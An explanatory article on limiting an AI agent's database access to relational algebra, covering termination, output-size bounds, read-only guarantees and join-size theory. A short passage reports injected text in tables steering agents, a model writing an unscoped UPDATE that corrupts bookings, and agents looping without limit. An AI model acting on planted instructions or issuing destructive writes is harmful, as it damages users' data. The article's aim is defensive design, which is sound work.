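# Limiting an AI agent's database access to relational algebra: what is guaranteed, and what recursion and aggregates change

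## What is relational algebra, and what would it promise for an agent's queries?

Relational algebra is a small set of operations on tables. Each operation takes one or two tables and produces a new table, so simple operations can be nested to form long queries. *A Relational Model of Data for Large Shared Data Banks* (Codd, 1970) proposed that users of a database should see its contents as tables. The algebra developed from that proposal and remains the theoretical core of SQL, the standard language for querying relational databases.

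For most of its history, relational algebra mattered mainly to people who build databases and theorists who study them, but AI agents may give it another use. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading their results, and many agents now write their own database queries. In SQL, a statement can delete records, and a single query can run forever. A tool that accepted only the classical operators of relational algebra would rule out both, whatever the model wrote. Whether to accept that restriction depends on how much the guarantees matter in practice and which features of SQL actually remove them.

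### How an agent uses a query tool

*Beyond Document Retrieval* (Ahmed, 2026) gives the example question "How many open orders does Acme Corp have?" No document contains the answer, so the model has to translate the question into a database query. The model has no direct access to the tables. It writes the query as text, and software called the query tool either runs it on the database or rejects it. If the query runs, the tool adds the resulting rows as text to the model's context, which is the material the model reads before it writes more. The model then puts the rows into words.

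The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside software, sets a format for this exchange in which a request names a tool and supplies its arguments. The announcement of the standard's July revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026) includes a sample request that calls a tool named "search" with the argument "otters"; for a query tool, the argument would be the query. The model chooses when to call a tool and what to send, although the specification recommends that a human be able to refuse a call.

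An agent usually needs several calls to answer one question. *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at "Text-to-Big SQL"?* (2026) tested agents on very large databases. In a typical run, the model lists the tables, reads the names and types of their columns, sends a query, and gets back either rows or an error message. The researchers stopped their agent after its first query because repeated attempts on data of that size can be expensive. Without such a stop, an agent can read the error, rewrite the query and try again. Tools often add their own limits, such as the read-only connection and default cap of 50 rows in *SQL Query Engine* (2026).

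### Relations and the six operators

A relation is a finite table with named columns. Codd treated it as a mathematical set of rows, so the rows have no order and no two are identical. The examples use two small relations.

**Person**

| id | name | city |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada | Oslo |
| 2 | Bo | Oslo |
| 3 | Cem | Bergen |
| 4 | Dina | Oslo |
| 5 | Eli | Bergen |

**Manages**

| boss | worker |
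|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 |

The numbers in Manages are ids from Person. Ada manages Bo and Cem, and Cem manages Dina and Eli.

A classical query is any expression that combines relations, and constants such as "Oslo", using the six operators below and nothing else.

| Operator | What it does | Example in SQL | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection (π) | keeps some columns, drops the others | `SELECT DISTINCT city FROM Person` | Oslo; Bergen |
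| Selection (σ) | keeps the rows that meet a condition | `SELECT * FROM Person WHERE city = 'Oslo'` | the rows for Ada, Bo and Dina |
| Rename (ρ) | gives a column a new name | `SELECT boss, worker AS id FROM Manages` | the four rows of Manages, under the headings boss and id |
| Join (⋈) | combines rows that agree on every column the two relations share | `SELECT * FROM Person NATURAL JOIN (SELECT boss, worker AS id FROM Manages) AS m` | (2, Bo, Oslo, 1); (3, Cem, Bergen, 1); (4, Dina, Oslo, 3); (5, Eli, Bergen, 3) |
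| Union (∪) | puts the rows of two relations with the same columns together | `SELECT boss AS id FROM Manages UNION SELECT worker AS id FROM Manages` | 1; 2; 3; 4; 5 |
| Difference (−) | keeps the rows of the first relation that are absent from the second | `SELECT id FROM Person EXCEPT SELECT boss AS id FROM Manages` | 2; 4; 5 |

SQL's keyword SELECT can be confusing because it performs projection, while the WHERE clause performs selection. In textbook relational algebra, a selection condition compares a column with another column or with a constant, and it can combine such comparisons with "and", "or" and "not".

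The join in the table above works because the rename first gives Manages a column called id, which Person also has. Without the rename, the two relations share no columns, so every row of one matches every row of the other, and the join returns all 5 × 4 = 20 combinations. This result, called the Cartesian product, is easy to produce by mistake. Some textbooks treat the Cartesian product as a separate operator, but here it is a join with no shared columns.

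The textbook chapter *Adding Negation* notes that dropping any one of the six operators loses some queries. Difference expresses "not". For example, the other five operators cannot express the chapter's query for the Hitchcock films in which Hitchcock did not act. Negation causes problems in other query languages. In unrestricted logic, a query for every x that did not act in *Cries and Whispers* has an infinite answer, since any number or string of letters qualifies. Difference avoids this because it starts from a finite relation and only removes rows.

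An agent could work within these limits without learning a new notation, by using a subset of SQL. Lanzinger (2025) explains in *Relational Query Languages* that SELECT, FROM and WHERE with equality conditions, plus UNION and EXCEPT, can express exactly the same queries as the algebra's six operators, provided that duplicate rows are removed from every result.

### One question, step by step

Suppose a user asks for the names of people in Oslo who manage nobody. The agent can get there in six steps:

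1. Select the rows of Person with city Oslo. This leaves Ada, Bo and Dina.
2. Project those rows onto id, which gives 1, 2 and 4.
3. Project Manages onto boss and rename the column to id. The managers are 1 and 3.
4. Take the difference of the two lists, {1, 2, 4} − {1, 3} = {2, 4}.
5. Join the result with Person, to recover the names that step 2 threw away.
6. Project onto name. The answer is Bo and Dina.

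As a single expression, with the details of each operator in square brackets, this reads:

`π[name](Person ⋈ (π[id](σ[city = 'Oslo'](Person)) − ρ[boss→id](π[boss](Manages))))`

In SQL it looks like this:

```
SELECT DISTINCT name
FROM Person NATURAL JOIN (
  SELECT id FROM Person WHERE city = 'Oslo'
  EXCEPT
  SELECT boss AS id FROM Manages
) AS non_managers
```

Subtracting the managers' names from the names of people in Oslo would replace steps 2 to 5 and give the right answer on these tables, but it can fail when two people share a name. If Dina were also named Ada, the subtraction would remove both women because one of them is a manager, and the answer would be Bo alone. The algebra doesn't protect an agent from this kind of mistake, because the shorter query is valid and raises no error.

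### Sets, bags and the rest of SQL

Projecting Person onto city gives two rows, Oslo and Bergen, under set semantics, which removes duplicate rows from every result. Most database systems use bag semantics by default, which keeps duplicates. Without the word DISTINCT, `SELECT city FROM Person` returns five rows, three of them Oslo and two Bergen. The duplicates show how often each city occurs, but on a table of ten million people the result would have ten million rows. SQL mixes the two conventions, since a plain SELECT keeps duplicates while UNION and EXCEPT remove them by default.

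Much everyday SQL falls outside the six operators. Recursion applies a query repeatedly to its own results, which lets SQL follow a chain of managers of unknown length. Aggregates such as COUNT and SUM turn a group of rows into one value. Even Ahmed's simple question about open orders needs a count, so it falls outside the operators. Arithmetic such as `salary * 12` does too, as do functions, some of which can run arbitrary code that the database's owner has installed. ORDER BY has no counterpart because a relation has no order. Commands that write are also outside the operators. INSERT, UPDATE and DELETE change rows, CREATE and ALTER change the structure of the database, and GRANT and REVOKE change who may use it. SQL also has null, a marker for missing values, which the classical model lacks. The example tables contain no nulls.

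Arithmetic and most aggregates can also produce new values, such as a sum or an incremented counter. Classical operators, such as projection and join, only rearrange and discard values from the active domain, which was Codd's term for the values in the database at a given moment. Later theory adds the constants in the query to the active domain. Codd expected programmers to define arithmetic functions in the surrounding programming language and call them from queries.

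### The three promises

Take any classical query, under set semantics, and any database of finite tables. The restriction to six operators then promises the following.

1. The query finishes. Its evaluation stops after a finite number of steps and returns a relation.
2. The answer has an output bound. From the query and the number of rows in each table, one can calculate in advance a number that the rows of the answer cannot exceed.
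3. The query leaves the database unchanged. Afterwards every table holds exactly the rows that the query found there.

These promises hold for every query in the language, including the worst one, and a tool only needs to check which operators the query uses. Testing a model, by contrast, shows how often it writes a bad query. But a finite number of steps can still take a very long time, and a bound can be too large to be useful. None of the three promises concerns secrecy, since a classical query can read every row that the tool exposes.

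Guarantees of this kind matter more when a model writes the queries, partly because models make mistakes and partly because they read text written by other people, some of it stored in the tables they query. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) describes how such text can steer an agent away from its user's request. Defences make this less likely but don't rule it out, according to *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers et al., 2026), which presents a method for assessing the risks of agents. If the defences fail, the damage depends on what the agent's tools allow.

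The guarantee that every query will finish matters because an agent may run with nobody watching to cancel one that hangs. The Model Context Protocol recommends timeouts for such cases. A timeout frees the database, but it leaves the model without an answer, so the model may try again. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) examines agents stuck in this kind of cycle, repeatedly calling the model and its tools because no effective limit covers the loop. Guaranteeing that each query finishes does not limit how many queries the agent runs.

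A model is bad at judging how large a query's result will be, since it often sees little more than column names. Wang and colleagues point out that a model can hardly estimate how much computation a query will need without knowing how large the tables are or how unevenly their values are distributed. The forgotten rename combined tables of five and four rows into a result of twenty, and on real tables the same mistake multiplies thousands of rows by thousands. With an output bound, the tool can calculate the maximum size of the result before running the query, and refuse to run it if that is too large.

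A single mistake does the most damage when a query writes to the database. Van hamme and colleagues describe a scenario in which a developer makes a routine request and the model writes an UPDATE without the condition that should limit it, corrupting customers' bookings with no attacker involved. The scenario is hypothetical, but research on model-written queries makes it plausible. *MongoBench* (2026), a benchmark for a database that stores documents instead of tables, starts from the observation that a model can write a valid delete command without knowing which records it will remove. In *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* (2026), a model wrote SQL without being told the rules the data should obey. In all 60 trials, the SQL checked nothing, not even whether an id was already in use.

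This third promise is the easiest to get by other means. In the bookings case, Van hamme and colleagues find that a read-only database account removes the path to the damage, and their risk rating falls from high to moderate. An operator who fears only stray writes can therefore get much of the needed protection without relational algebra. The case for the six operators must rest mostly on the other two promises, that queries end and that the size of their answers can be known beforehand.

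## Why does every classical query finish?

A classical query cannot repeat a step. It is a finite tree whose leaves are tables or constants and whose other nodes are operators. The query for people in Oslo who manage nobody has three leaves (Person twice, Manages once) and seven operators. Evaluation starts at the leaves, runs each operator once and ends with the one at the top.

### The proof

The proof is by induction on the number of operators. A query with no operators is a table or a constant relation. Both are finite, so returning one takes finitely many steps. Now take a larger query, and suppose that every query with fewer operators finishes and returns a finite relation. The top operator has one or two inputs, and each is a smaller query, so it finishes with a finite relation. The remaining step is to check that each operator stops when its inputs are finite. The table gives a simple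 procedure for each operator, on inputs of m and n rows.

| Operator | Procedure | Most work needed |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | test the condition on each row | m tests |
| Projection | shorten each row, then drop it if an identical row is already in the result | m(m − 1)/2 comparisons |
| Rename | change a heading | one change |
| Join | compare each row of one input with each row of the other | m × n comparisons |
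| Union | copy the first input, then add each row of the second that is not already there | m × n comparisons |
| Difference | look for each row of the first input in the second | m × n comparisons |

Every procedure stops and produces a finite relation, which completes the induction. In the Oslo query, the difference compares three ids with two, and the join checks 5 × 2 = 10 pairs. None of the procedures writes to its inputs, so by the same induction, the query leaves the database unchanged.

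Real systems rarely run a query in the order it was written. The system translates the query into algebra, rewrites it into an equivalent expression that should run faster, and uses statistics about the data to choose among several plans (Schweikardt, Schwentick and Segoufin, *Database theory*, 2011). The chosen plan is still a finite tree of operators, so the proof applies to it too.

### What a selection condition may contain

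The proof assumes that testing a selection condition on a row always finishes. This is true in a classical query because a condition contains finitely many comparisons, such as `boss = worker` or `city = 'Oslo'`, and each takes finitely many steps.

The proof fails if the condition can call an arbitrary function. In `WHERE f(id) = 1`, f could be a program that loops forever on the number 3, and the query would then hang even on a five-row table if one row had that id. A tool cannot reject every such function and accept all the others, because no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will stop. The function could also write to a table.

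Adding simple arithmetic to a query language with loops can remove any general limit on a program's time and memory. The textbook chapter *Highly Expressive Languages* shows this by adding integer variables to relational algebra with loops. Programs can increase these variables, decrease them and test them for zero, which lets them compute every computable function on the integers.

A function that always stops and has no side effects, such as one that converts text to capitals, is safe in a selection. Selection only keeps or drops rows, so the converted text never reaches the result. The same function could create new values if it were used to fill a column of the answer.

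### How many rows can a fixed set of values form?

The induction depends on the query being a tree, so it fails once a language has loops. Another argument limits the size of results and still works when there are loops. It has three conditions:

1. The language creates no new values.
2. It removes duplicate rows from every result.
3. The query fixes the number of columns in every relation it builds.

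Let d be the number of values in the active domain and a the number of columns in a result. Each column has d possible values, so a result without duplicates can have at most d^a rows. With d = 1,000, the limit is one million rows for two columns and one billion for three, however many operators the query has.

The example tables contain 12 different values: five ids, five names and two cities. A classical query on these tables that adds no other constants can return at most 12 rows if the result has one column, or 144 if it has two.

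Classical queries meet all three conditions under set semantics. Their operators only rearrange and discard existing values, and the query's text and the table headings determine the number of columns.

Queries that test values only for equality also produce no new values for a more general reason. *Expressiveness and Complexity*, from the same textbook, calls such queries generic, meaning that consistently renaming the values in the database renames the values in the answer in the same way. Constants mentioned in the query keep their names. Suppose a finite answer contained a value z found in neither the database nor the query. Swapping z with another value absent from the database, the query and the answer would leave the database unchanged, so the answer could not change. But the swap would also have to replace z in the answer, which is a contradiction. This argument doesn't apply to arithmetic,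 because the result of 2 + 3 depends on what the values are, and renaming 2 to 7 changes the sum.

The limit disappears if any one of these conditions fails. If a loop can add 1 to a value, a single column can hold 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. If relations keep duplicates, the same row can appear any number of times. If relations can gain columns, the number of different rows that two values can form doubles with each added column, from 2 with one column to 16 with four.

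*Computable Queries for Relational Data Bases* (Chandra and Harel, 1980) presents QL, a language that combines a simple algebra with a loop. QL's operators can add a column to a relation or remove one, so a program can use the number of columns as a counter. Counters and loops are enough to simulate any computer program, including programs that never stop.

The d^a limit alone doesn't prove that a query finishes. *Recursion and Negation*, another chapter of the textbook, uses the limit to show that loops over relations need only modest memory, and then gives a loop that never ends. The loop starts with a one-column relation T that contains only 0, and on each pass it replaces T with {0, 1} − T. T becomes {1}, then {0}, then {1} again. The loop stops only when a pass leaves T unchanged, so it runs forever, although T never has more than one row. A loop that only adds rows must stop because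 it eventually has no rows left to add, which is why recursion can be safe under the same three conditions.

### Why difference is safe and complement is not

Difference can return only rows of its first input. The complement of a relation, meaning all rows that are not in it, has no such limit. It depends on which values are supposed to exist, which the relation doesn't specify. For example, the bosses in Manages are 1 and 3. If the possible values are the ids in Person, the non-bosses are 2, 4 and 5. If they are all the values in the two tables, there are ten non-bosses, including Ada and Oslo. If they are the whole numbers, there are infinitely many.

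Designers of question-answering systems faced this difficulty before relational databases were in use. Di Paola (1971), in *The Solvability of the Decision Problem for Classes of Proper Formulas*, recounts an example by J. L. Kuhns, who worked on the theory behind a system at the RAND Corporation. The question was "Who did not write *Meaning and Necessity*?" The computer could list every name in its dictionary except that of the author, R. Carnap, but then adding an unrelated name to the dictionary would change the answer.

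RAND's system took its questions as formulas of logic. The database version of such a language is relational calculus, in which a query states the condition that rows must meet and leaves the system to find them. In the calculus, the ids of people in Oslo who manage nobody are:

`{x | ∃n Person(x, n, 'Oslo') ∧ ¬∃w Manages(x, w)}`

The formula selects the values x for which Person contains the row (x, n, Oslo) for some name n and Manages contains no row (x, w) for any w. Without the condition on Person, it would select the complement of the first column of Manages.

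A calculus query is domain independent if its answer stays the same whichever set of values its variables range over, provided that the set includes the active domain. A query can fail this test even if its answer is always finite. *Adding Negation* gives the example of a query for every x that a relation R pairs with every value. Suppose R pairs 3 with each number from 1 to 5. If the variables range over only those five numbers, the answer is 3, but if they also range over 6, the answer is empty. A query without "not" can also depend on the domain. For example, if a query asks for all pairs (x, y) where x acted in one film or y acted in another, y can be any value whenever x acted in the first film.

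A tool that accepted calculus should therefore reject formulas that are not domain independent. Di Paola (1969) proved in *The recursive unsolvability of the decision problem for the class of definite formulas* that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary formula is domain independent. "Definite" is Kuhns's word for domain-independent formulas.

An algorithm for domain independence could also decide whether a query can ever return a row, which Schweikardt and colleagues report is undecidable for relational algebra and calculus. It would do so by testing a domain-independent formula φ with the added condition "and some value exists that occurs in neither the tables nor the query". If φ has an empty answer on every database, so does the combined formula, which is therefore domain independent. If φ returns a row on some database, the combined formula returns that row only when the domain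 contains a spare value, so the combined formula is not domain independent.

The algebra avoids the problem by its syntax. It has no complement operator, and every expression built from the six operators is domain independent.

Codd's theorem shows that relational algebra and domain-independent calculus can express the same queries, so this safety does not reduce expressive power compared with that calculus. *Codd's Theorem*, a lecture by Lanzinger (2024), lists other languages with exactly the same power, including Datalog (a language of if-then rules) with negation but without recursion.

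The proof in *Adding Negation* translates queries piece by piece. In the translation from algebra to calculus, union becomes "or", join becomes "and", and projection becomes "there exists". The difference R − S becomes "in R and not in S", so the "not" only removes rows from R.

In the other direction, the translation first builds a one-column relation D of all values in the active domain, which is the union of every column of every table and the query's constants. It then replaces "not in S", for a two-column relation S, with (D × D) − S. For Manages this gives 144 − 4 = 140 pairs, including useless ones such as (Oslo, Ada). An agent can therefore still ask for a complement, but its query must build the set to subtract from.

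### How long can a finite evaluation take?

How fast the time and memory a query needs will grow depends on whether the data or the query gets larger. Database theorists use the term "data complexity" when the query is fixed and only the data grows, and "combined complexity" when both the query and the data are part of the input.

For a fixed query, evaluation time is polynomial in the size of the data. According to Schweikardt and colleagues, if no intermediate result has more than k columns, evaluation takes time on the order of d^k, where d is the number of values in the data. The exponent k doesn't change as the tables grow. Doubling d multiplies this bound by 4 when k = 2 and by 64 when k = 6, so the bound can grow quickly even though it is polynomial.

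*First Order, Fixpoint, and While* proves that testing whether a given row belongs to a fixed query's answer takes working memory proportional to the logarithm of the database's size. The method tries possible values for each variable in turn and stores only its current position in the data. Recording one position among a billion takes 30 bits.

The chapter also shows that the work divides well among processors. With one processor for each combination of a subexpression and a possible row, evaluation takes a constant number of parallel steps, however large the tables are. This is a theoretical model, since the number of processors is polynomial in the size of the data, but the chapter presents such results as part of the reason relational databases succeeded.

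Evaluation is harder when the query is part of the input, as it is for a tool that must accept whatever a model writes. The problem is then PSPACE-complete. This means that it can be solved with memory polynomial in the size of the input, with no limit on time, and that it is at least as hard as every other problem that can be solved this way. A polynomial-time method for evaluating all classical queries would imply that P equals NP, and no such method is known. Krötzsch (2018) notes in the lecture course *Database Theory* that restricting the language to domain-independent queries doesn't make the problem easier.

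Schweikardt and colleagues point out that the problem stays PSPACE-complete even on databases with only two values. The two values can stand for true and false, so a query can encode a logical puzzle of the form "is there an x such that for every y there is a z…". Fifty such variables have 2^50 combinations, more than a quadrillion, so a one-page query over a two-row table could take a computer years to evaluate.

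Everyday SQL is still usually fast. According to the survey, this is because the hardest queries have a complicated structure that seldom occurs in practice, and because most queries are short while the data is large. But a model limited to the six operators can still write unusual queries, some of which could take years, so the agent needs a time limit.

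## How large can the answer to a classical query be?

The answer to a classical query always has a maximum size, but that maximum can be more rows than any computer could store. The Cartesian product of five copies of a 1,000-row table has a quadrillion rows. A tool meant to refuse oversized queries therefore needs a bound that is quick to calculate and close to the real size. The d^a limit counts the values that could fill each column but doesn't account for what the query does. Better bounds use the query's operators and the sizes of the tables.

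### A bound for each operator

Each operator limits the size of its result. For inputs of m and n rows, the limits are:

| Operator | Most rows in the result |
|---|---|
| Selection | m |
| Projection | m |
| Rename | m |
| Join | m × n |
| Union | m + n |
| Difference | m |

A tool can apply these limits from the leaves of a query upwards. In the query for people in Oslo who manage nobody, the difference has at most five rows, because its first input comes from the five rows of Person. The join with Person then has at most 5 × 5 = 25 rows, and so does the answer. The d^a limit for a one-column answer is lower, at 12 rows. The tool can calculate both limits and use the smaller, although the actual answer has two rows.

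A simpler formula needs only two numbers. Let k be the number of times a query mentions a table or a constant relation, counting repeats, and let n be a number, at least 2, that none of their sizes exceeds. The answer then has at most n^k rows. The proof goes by induction on the query:

- A single table has at most n rows, which is n^1.
- Selection, projection and rename add no rows and no mentions.
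- A join of two subqueries with i and j mentions has at most n^i × n^j = n^(i+j) rows.
- A union of the same two has at most n^i + n^j rows. This is no more than n^(i+j), because the sum of two numbers that are both at least 2 never exceeds their product.
- A difference has no more rows than its first input.

The formula fails for n = 1, since the union of two one-row tables can have two rows, but 1² is 1. For the Oslo query, which mentions three tables of at most five rows, the formula gives 125.

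The formula is crude, but some queries reach it. Suppose T has one column, x, with 1,000 different values:

```
SELECT a.x AS x1, b.x AS x2, c.x AS x3, d.x AS x4, e.x AS x5
FROM T AS a, T AS b, T AS c, T AS d, T AS e
```

The five copies share no columns after renaming, so the query returns all 1,000^5 = 10^15 combinations of rows. At a million rows per second, returning them would take about 32 years. The query uses only renames and joins, so all three promises hold for it.

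### What duplicates and named subqueries add

SQL's WITH clause gives an intermediate result a name, and the rest of the query can use that name as often as it likes. This lets a short query mention a table many times. Suppose t0 has one column, x, with ten different values:

```
WITH t1 AS (SELECT a.x FROM t0 AS a CROSS JOIN t0 AS b),
     t2 AS (SELECT a.x FROM t1 AS a CROSS JOIN t1 AS b),
     t3 AS (SELECT a.x FROM t2 AS a CROSS JOIN t2 AS b),
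     t4 AS (SELECT a.x FROM t3 AS a CROSS JOIN t3 AS b)
SELECT x FROM t4
```

Each step joins the previous result with a copy of itself and keeps one column. SQL keeps duplicates by default, so the number of rows grows from 10 to 100, then 10,000, then 10^8, then 10^16. Replacing every name with its definition gives a query that mentions t0 sixteen times, so n^k is also 10^16. A fifth step would give 10^32 rows.

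Under set semantics, each projection removes duplicates, so t1 to t4 all contain the same ten rows. The largest intermediate result is a product of 100 rows. In SQL, every step needs DISTINCT to keep the intermediate results this small. A single DISTINCT in the last line also cuts the answer to ten rows, but the database may build all 10^16 rows first if its optimizer doesn't remove duplicates earlier.

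Set semantics keeps the result small here because each step keeps only one column. If each step renamed and kept all columns, t4 would have 16 columns and 10^16 different rows. Named subqueries can therefore produce enormous results whether or not duplicates are kept, but with duplicates, even a one-column result can be that large.

The n^k bound still holds when SQL keeps duplicates, because copies multiply in a join and add up in a union just as different rows do, but the d^a limit no longer applies. In *LpBound*, Zhang, Mayer and colleagues (2025) bound such a query by treating it as if it kept every column. `SELECT city FROM Person` returns exactly as many rows as `SELECT * FROM Person`, so a bound for the second also works for the first.

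### The triangle query

The n^k formula doesn't account for columns that the joined tables share, which can lower the maximum a great deal. Suppose a table lists pairs of people who know each other, and a user asks for every group of three who all know one another. The query joins three renamed copies of the table, R(a, b), S(b, c) and T(c, a), each with N rows.

The formula gives a bound of N³ rows. A tighter bound is N², because any two of the tables already contain all three columns, and joining the third can only remove rows. The true maximum is about N^1.5. For N = 10,000, these come to a trillion, a hundred million and one million rows.

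Ngo, Ré and Rudra (2013), in *Skew Strikes Back*, a survey of join algorithms, give a short proof:

1. Choose a value of a. Suppose it occurs in r rows of R and t rows of T. An answer with this value takes its b from one of the r rows and its c from one of the t rows, so there are at most r × t such answers.
2. The pair (b, c) must also be a row of S, so there are at most |S| such answers, where |S| is the number of rows in S.
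3. The smaller of two numbers is at most the square root of their product. The value therefore has at most √(r × t × |S|) answers.
4. Add this up over all values of a. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the sum of √r × √t is at most the square root of the sum of all r, times the square root of the sum of all t. Those two sums are at most |R| and |T|.

The join returns at most √(|R| × |S| × |T|) rows, which is N^1.5 when all three tables have N rows. Some joins reach this bound. If each column has 100 possible values and each table contains all 10,000 pairs, the join returns all 100³ = 1,000,000 combinations.

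### The Atserias-Grohe-Marx bound

Atserias, Grohe and Marx (2017), in *Size bounds and query plans for relational joins*, extend this result to joins of any number of tables. They assign each table a weight of zero or more. The weights form a fractional edge cover if, for every column, the weights of the tables that contain it add up to at least 1. For any fractional edge cover, the size of the answer is at most the product of the table sizes, each raised to the power of that table's weight.

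In the triangle query, each column appears in two tables, so a weight of ½ on each table is enough, and the bound is again √(|R| × |S| × |T|). Giving R and T weight 1 and S weight 0 is also a cover, with the bound |R| × |T|. Which bound is smaller depends on the table sizes. In an example from Ngo and colleagues, R and T have one row each and S has N rows, so the first bound is √N and the second is 1, the exact maximum. Finding the best weights is a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem that computers solve quickly.

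For tables of N rows each, the best weights give:

| Join | Weights | Bound | n^k formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| R(x, y), S(y, z) | 1, 1 | N² | N² |
| R(x, y), S(y, z), T(z, u) | 1, 0, 1 | N² | N³ |
| Three people who all know one another (3 tables) | ½ each | N^1.5 | N³ |
| Four people who all know one another (6 tables) | ⅓ each | N² | N^6 |

The general proof uses entropy, which measures the uncertainty of a random choice. If we pick a row uniformly at random from an answer of M rows, the entropy of the choice is log M. The part of the row in R's columns is always a row of R, so its entropy is at most log |R|. By Shearer's lemma, if every column belongs to at least q of the parts, the entropies of the parts add up to at least q times the entropy of the whole row. In the triangle query q is 2, so log |R| + log |S| + log |T| is at least 2 log M, which is the same bound as before. For other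 fractional weights, we count some tables several times.

Atserias and colleagues also prove that no general formula based on table sizes can give a much tighter bound. For every join, there are arbitrarily large databases that reach the bound. If the exact size of every table is fixed, the true maximum can be lower, but by a factor of at most 2^c, where c is the number of columns. That factor doesn't grow with the data. A fast algorithm that greatly narrowed this gap for all queries would imply that randomized algorithms can solve every problem in NP quickly and without error, which most experts doubt.

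A tool can use this bound for each group of joins in a classical query and the operator limits for everything else. In the Oslo query, the last join combines Person with a list of ids. Person alone contains all the columns, so it can have weight 1 and the list weight 0, which lowers the bound from 25 rows to five.

### Intermediate results and worst-case optimal joins

A query with a small answer can still take a lot of computation, because most database systems join two tables at a time, and the first join may produce many rows that the next one discards.

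Ngo and colleagues construct tables on which this happens for the triangle query. Each column has one hub value and m ordinary values, and each table contains every pair that includes at least one hub, so it has 2m + 1 rows. Each answer must contain at least two hubs, so there are 3m + 1 answers. But joining any two of the tables matches every value paired with the shared hub in one table with every value paired with it in the other, and produces m² + 3m + 1 rows. (The survey gives m² + m, a slight undercount that doesn't affect the argument.) With m = 1,000, each table has 2,001 rows and the answer has 3,001, but the intermediate result has 1,003,001. Adding projections to the plan doesn't avoid the quadratic growth.

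The gap can be much wider for larger joins. Atserias and colleagues construct queries whose answers have no more rows than the whole database, but every plan that uses only two-table joins builds an intermediate result of at least |D|^(log |Q| / 5) rows. Here |D| is the number of rows in the database and |Q| is the size of the query, so the exponent grows with the size of the query. A plan that also uses projections takes roughly cubic time in this case.

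The proof of the triangle bound also gives an algorithm that avoids the problem. For each value of a, the algorithm compares r × t with |S|. If r × t is smaller, it forms the r × t pairs and looks each one up in S. Otherwise, it goes through S and looks up each row's values in R and T. On the hub tables, it goes through S once for the hub and checks a single pair for each ordinary value, so the work grows in proportion to N. With suitable indexes, the work on any three tables of N rows grows no faster than N^1.5.

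An algorithm of this kind is worst-case optimal, meaning that its running time is roughly proportional to the largest answer that tables of the given sizes could produce. *Worst-case Optimal Join Algorithms* (2012) presented the first such algorithm that works for all joins. *Leapfrog Triejoin* (2012) soon followed with a simpler method. According to Ngo and colleagues, a commercial database was using that method before anyone discovered that it was optimal. *Optimal Join Algorithms Meet Top-k* (2020) points out that the guarantee of these algorithms doesn't improve when the answer is small. For example, a triangle query that finds nothing may still take time on the order of N^1.5.

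An algorithm that must write out N^1.5 rows needs at least that many steps. Checking whether any answer exists could be faster, and some lower bounds for that task rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is the assumption that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time. For example, the search for k people who all know one another is a join of k(k − 1)/2 copies of the table. If the hypothesis is true, the exponent in the running time of this search must grow in proportion to k.

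OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, so this lower bound no longer has a proof. It may still be true, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes about such consequences in general. The refutation also doesn't make everyday queries faster. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new 3-SAT algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input that fits in a computer's memory. The bounds on answer size come only from counting rows and never depended on the hypothesis.

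### Using statistics to refuse a query

A tool that has only the table sizes and refuses every query whose output bound exceeds a threshold, such as 100,000 rows, will refuse far too many queries. Zhang and colleagues note that ordinary SQL queries almost never contain cycles like the triangle, and that for queries without cycles the Atserias-Grohe-Marx bound is a product of table sizes. For example, the join of Person with the renamed Manages has four rows, but the bound is 5 × 4 = 20.

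Statistics about the data can lower the bound. The degree of a value is the number of rows in which it appears in a given column. If every value in the shared column of S has degree at most b, each row of R matches at most b rows of S, so the join has at most |R| × b rows. For example, each id appears only once in Person, so each row of Manages matches at most one person. The bound is then 4 × 1 = 4, which is the exact size of the join.

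A maximum degree is less useful when one value is much more common than the rest. Suppose R and S have 1,000 rows each, and in both tables one value of the shared column appears 100 times while 900 others appear once. The product of the sizes gives an upper bound of 1,000,000 rows for the join, and the maximum degree gives 1,000 × 100 = 100,000. The exact size of the join is the sum, over all values, of the value's degree in R times its degree in S. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is at most the square root of the sum of squared degrees in R times the square root of the same sum for S. Both sums are 100² + 900 = 10,900, so the join has at most 10,900 rows. It has exactly that many if the two tables contain the same values and the same one is common in both.

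Zhang and colleagues' program, LpBound, also uses sums of cubes and higher powers of the degrees. *Ambidextrous Degree Sequence Bounds for Pessimistic Cardinality Estimation* (2025) describes the infinite family of bounds such sums produce. LpBound solves a linear program to find the smallest bound its statistics support. In tests on three sets of queries, this required about half a millisecond per subquery, and the statistics took up at most a few megabytes.

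*Information Theory Strikes Back* (2025) reports that earlier systems that used only table sizes and maximum degrees had little practical effect, because their bounds were less accurate than ordinary estimates. LpBound is much more accurate, but its overestimates also grow with the number of tables. It handles joins, common selection conditions and grouping, but not subqueries, so a tool would have to combine it with the operator limits for union and difference. The bound is guaranteed only if the statistics are correct, so the answer can exceed it if rows are added after the statistics were last updated. Calculating the statistics took less than a minute for each set of test queries.

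When statistics describe combinations of columns, the best possible bound on the answer's size has a known definition, but nobody knows whether a computer can calculate it (Mengel 2026, *Size Bounds for CQs Under Acyclic Constraints*). The bound that programs can calculate is sometimes higher. In one known example it is N^4, while the true maximum is at most about N^3.91. For N = 1,000, where the example's tables may have up to a billion rows, these two figures differ by less than a factor of two. If the bound is slightly too high, the tool may reject a harmless query, but it won't let a dangerous one through.

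A query with a high upper bound may still return a small answer. *The Case for Cardinality Lower Bounds* (2026) presents xBound, which its creators believe is the first program to calculate useful guaranteed minimums for the size of a join. With both kinds of bound, a tool could accept a query whose maximum is below the threshold and reject one whose minimum is above it. For queries in between, it would have to guess or run them with a resource cap.

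### Why the optimizer's estimate is not a bound

Database systems estimate result sizes to choose a query plan, and a tool can often read the estimate without running the query, but its accuracy isn't guaranteed. For a join of two tables, a common formula multiplies their sizes and divides by the number of different values in the shared column, using the larger count if the tables differ. In the example with one common value, each table has 901 different values, so the estimate is 1,000 × 1,000 / 901, or about 1,110 rows, although the join can have 10,900.

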